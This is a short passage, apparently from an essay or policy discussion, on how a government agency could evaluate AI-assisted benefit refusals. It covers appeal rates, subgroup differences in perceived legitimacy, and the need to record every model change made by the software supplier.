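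People's answers about the right to decide would be more informative alongside records of what they did. The agency could count appeals and their success rate, recheck some refusals that nobody appealed, and compare how promptly people in each group reported changes in their income. It could also identify people who never applied again.

Results for each group would matter as much as the average. Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Black Americans rated judges' legitimacy higher than White and Hispanic Americans did when AI was involved. In other experiments, however, having a human reviewer reassured Black liberals about an algorithm less than it reassured White participants. A programme that surveyed too few people in each group would miss such differences.

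The researchers would also need a record of every change to the software. If the supplier replaced the model halfway through, people refused in the first year would have been reacting to a different system from people refused in the second, and an average across both years might not describe either group.
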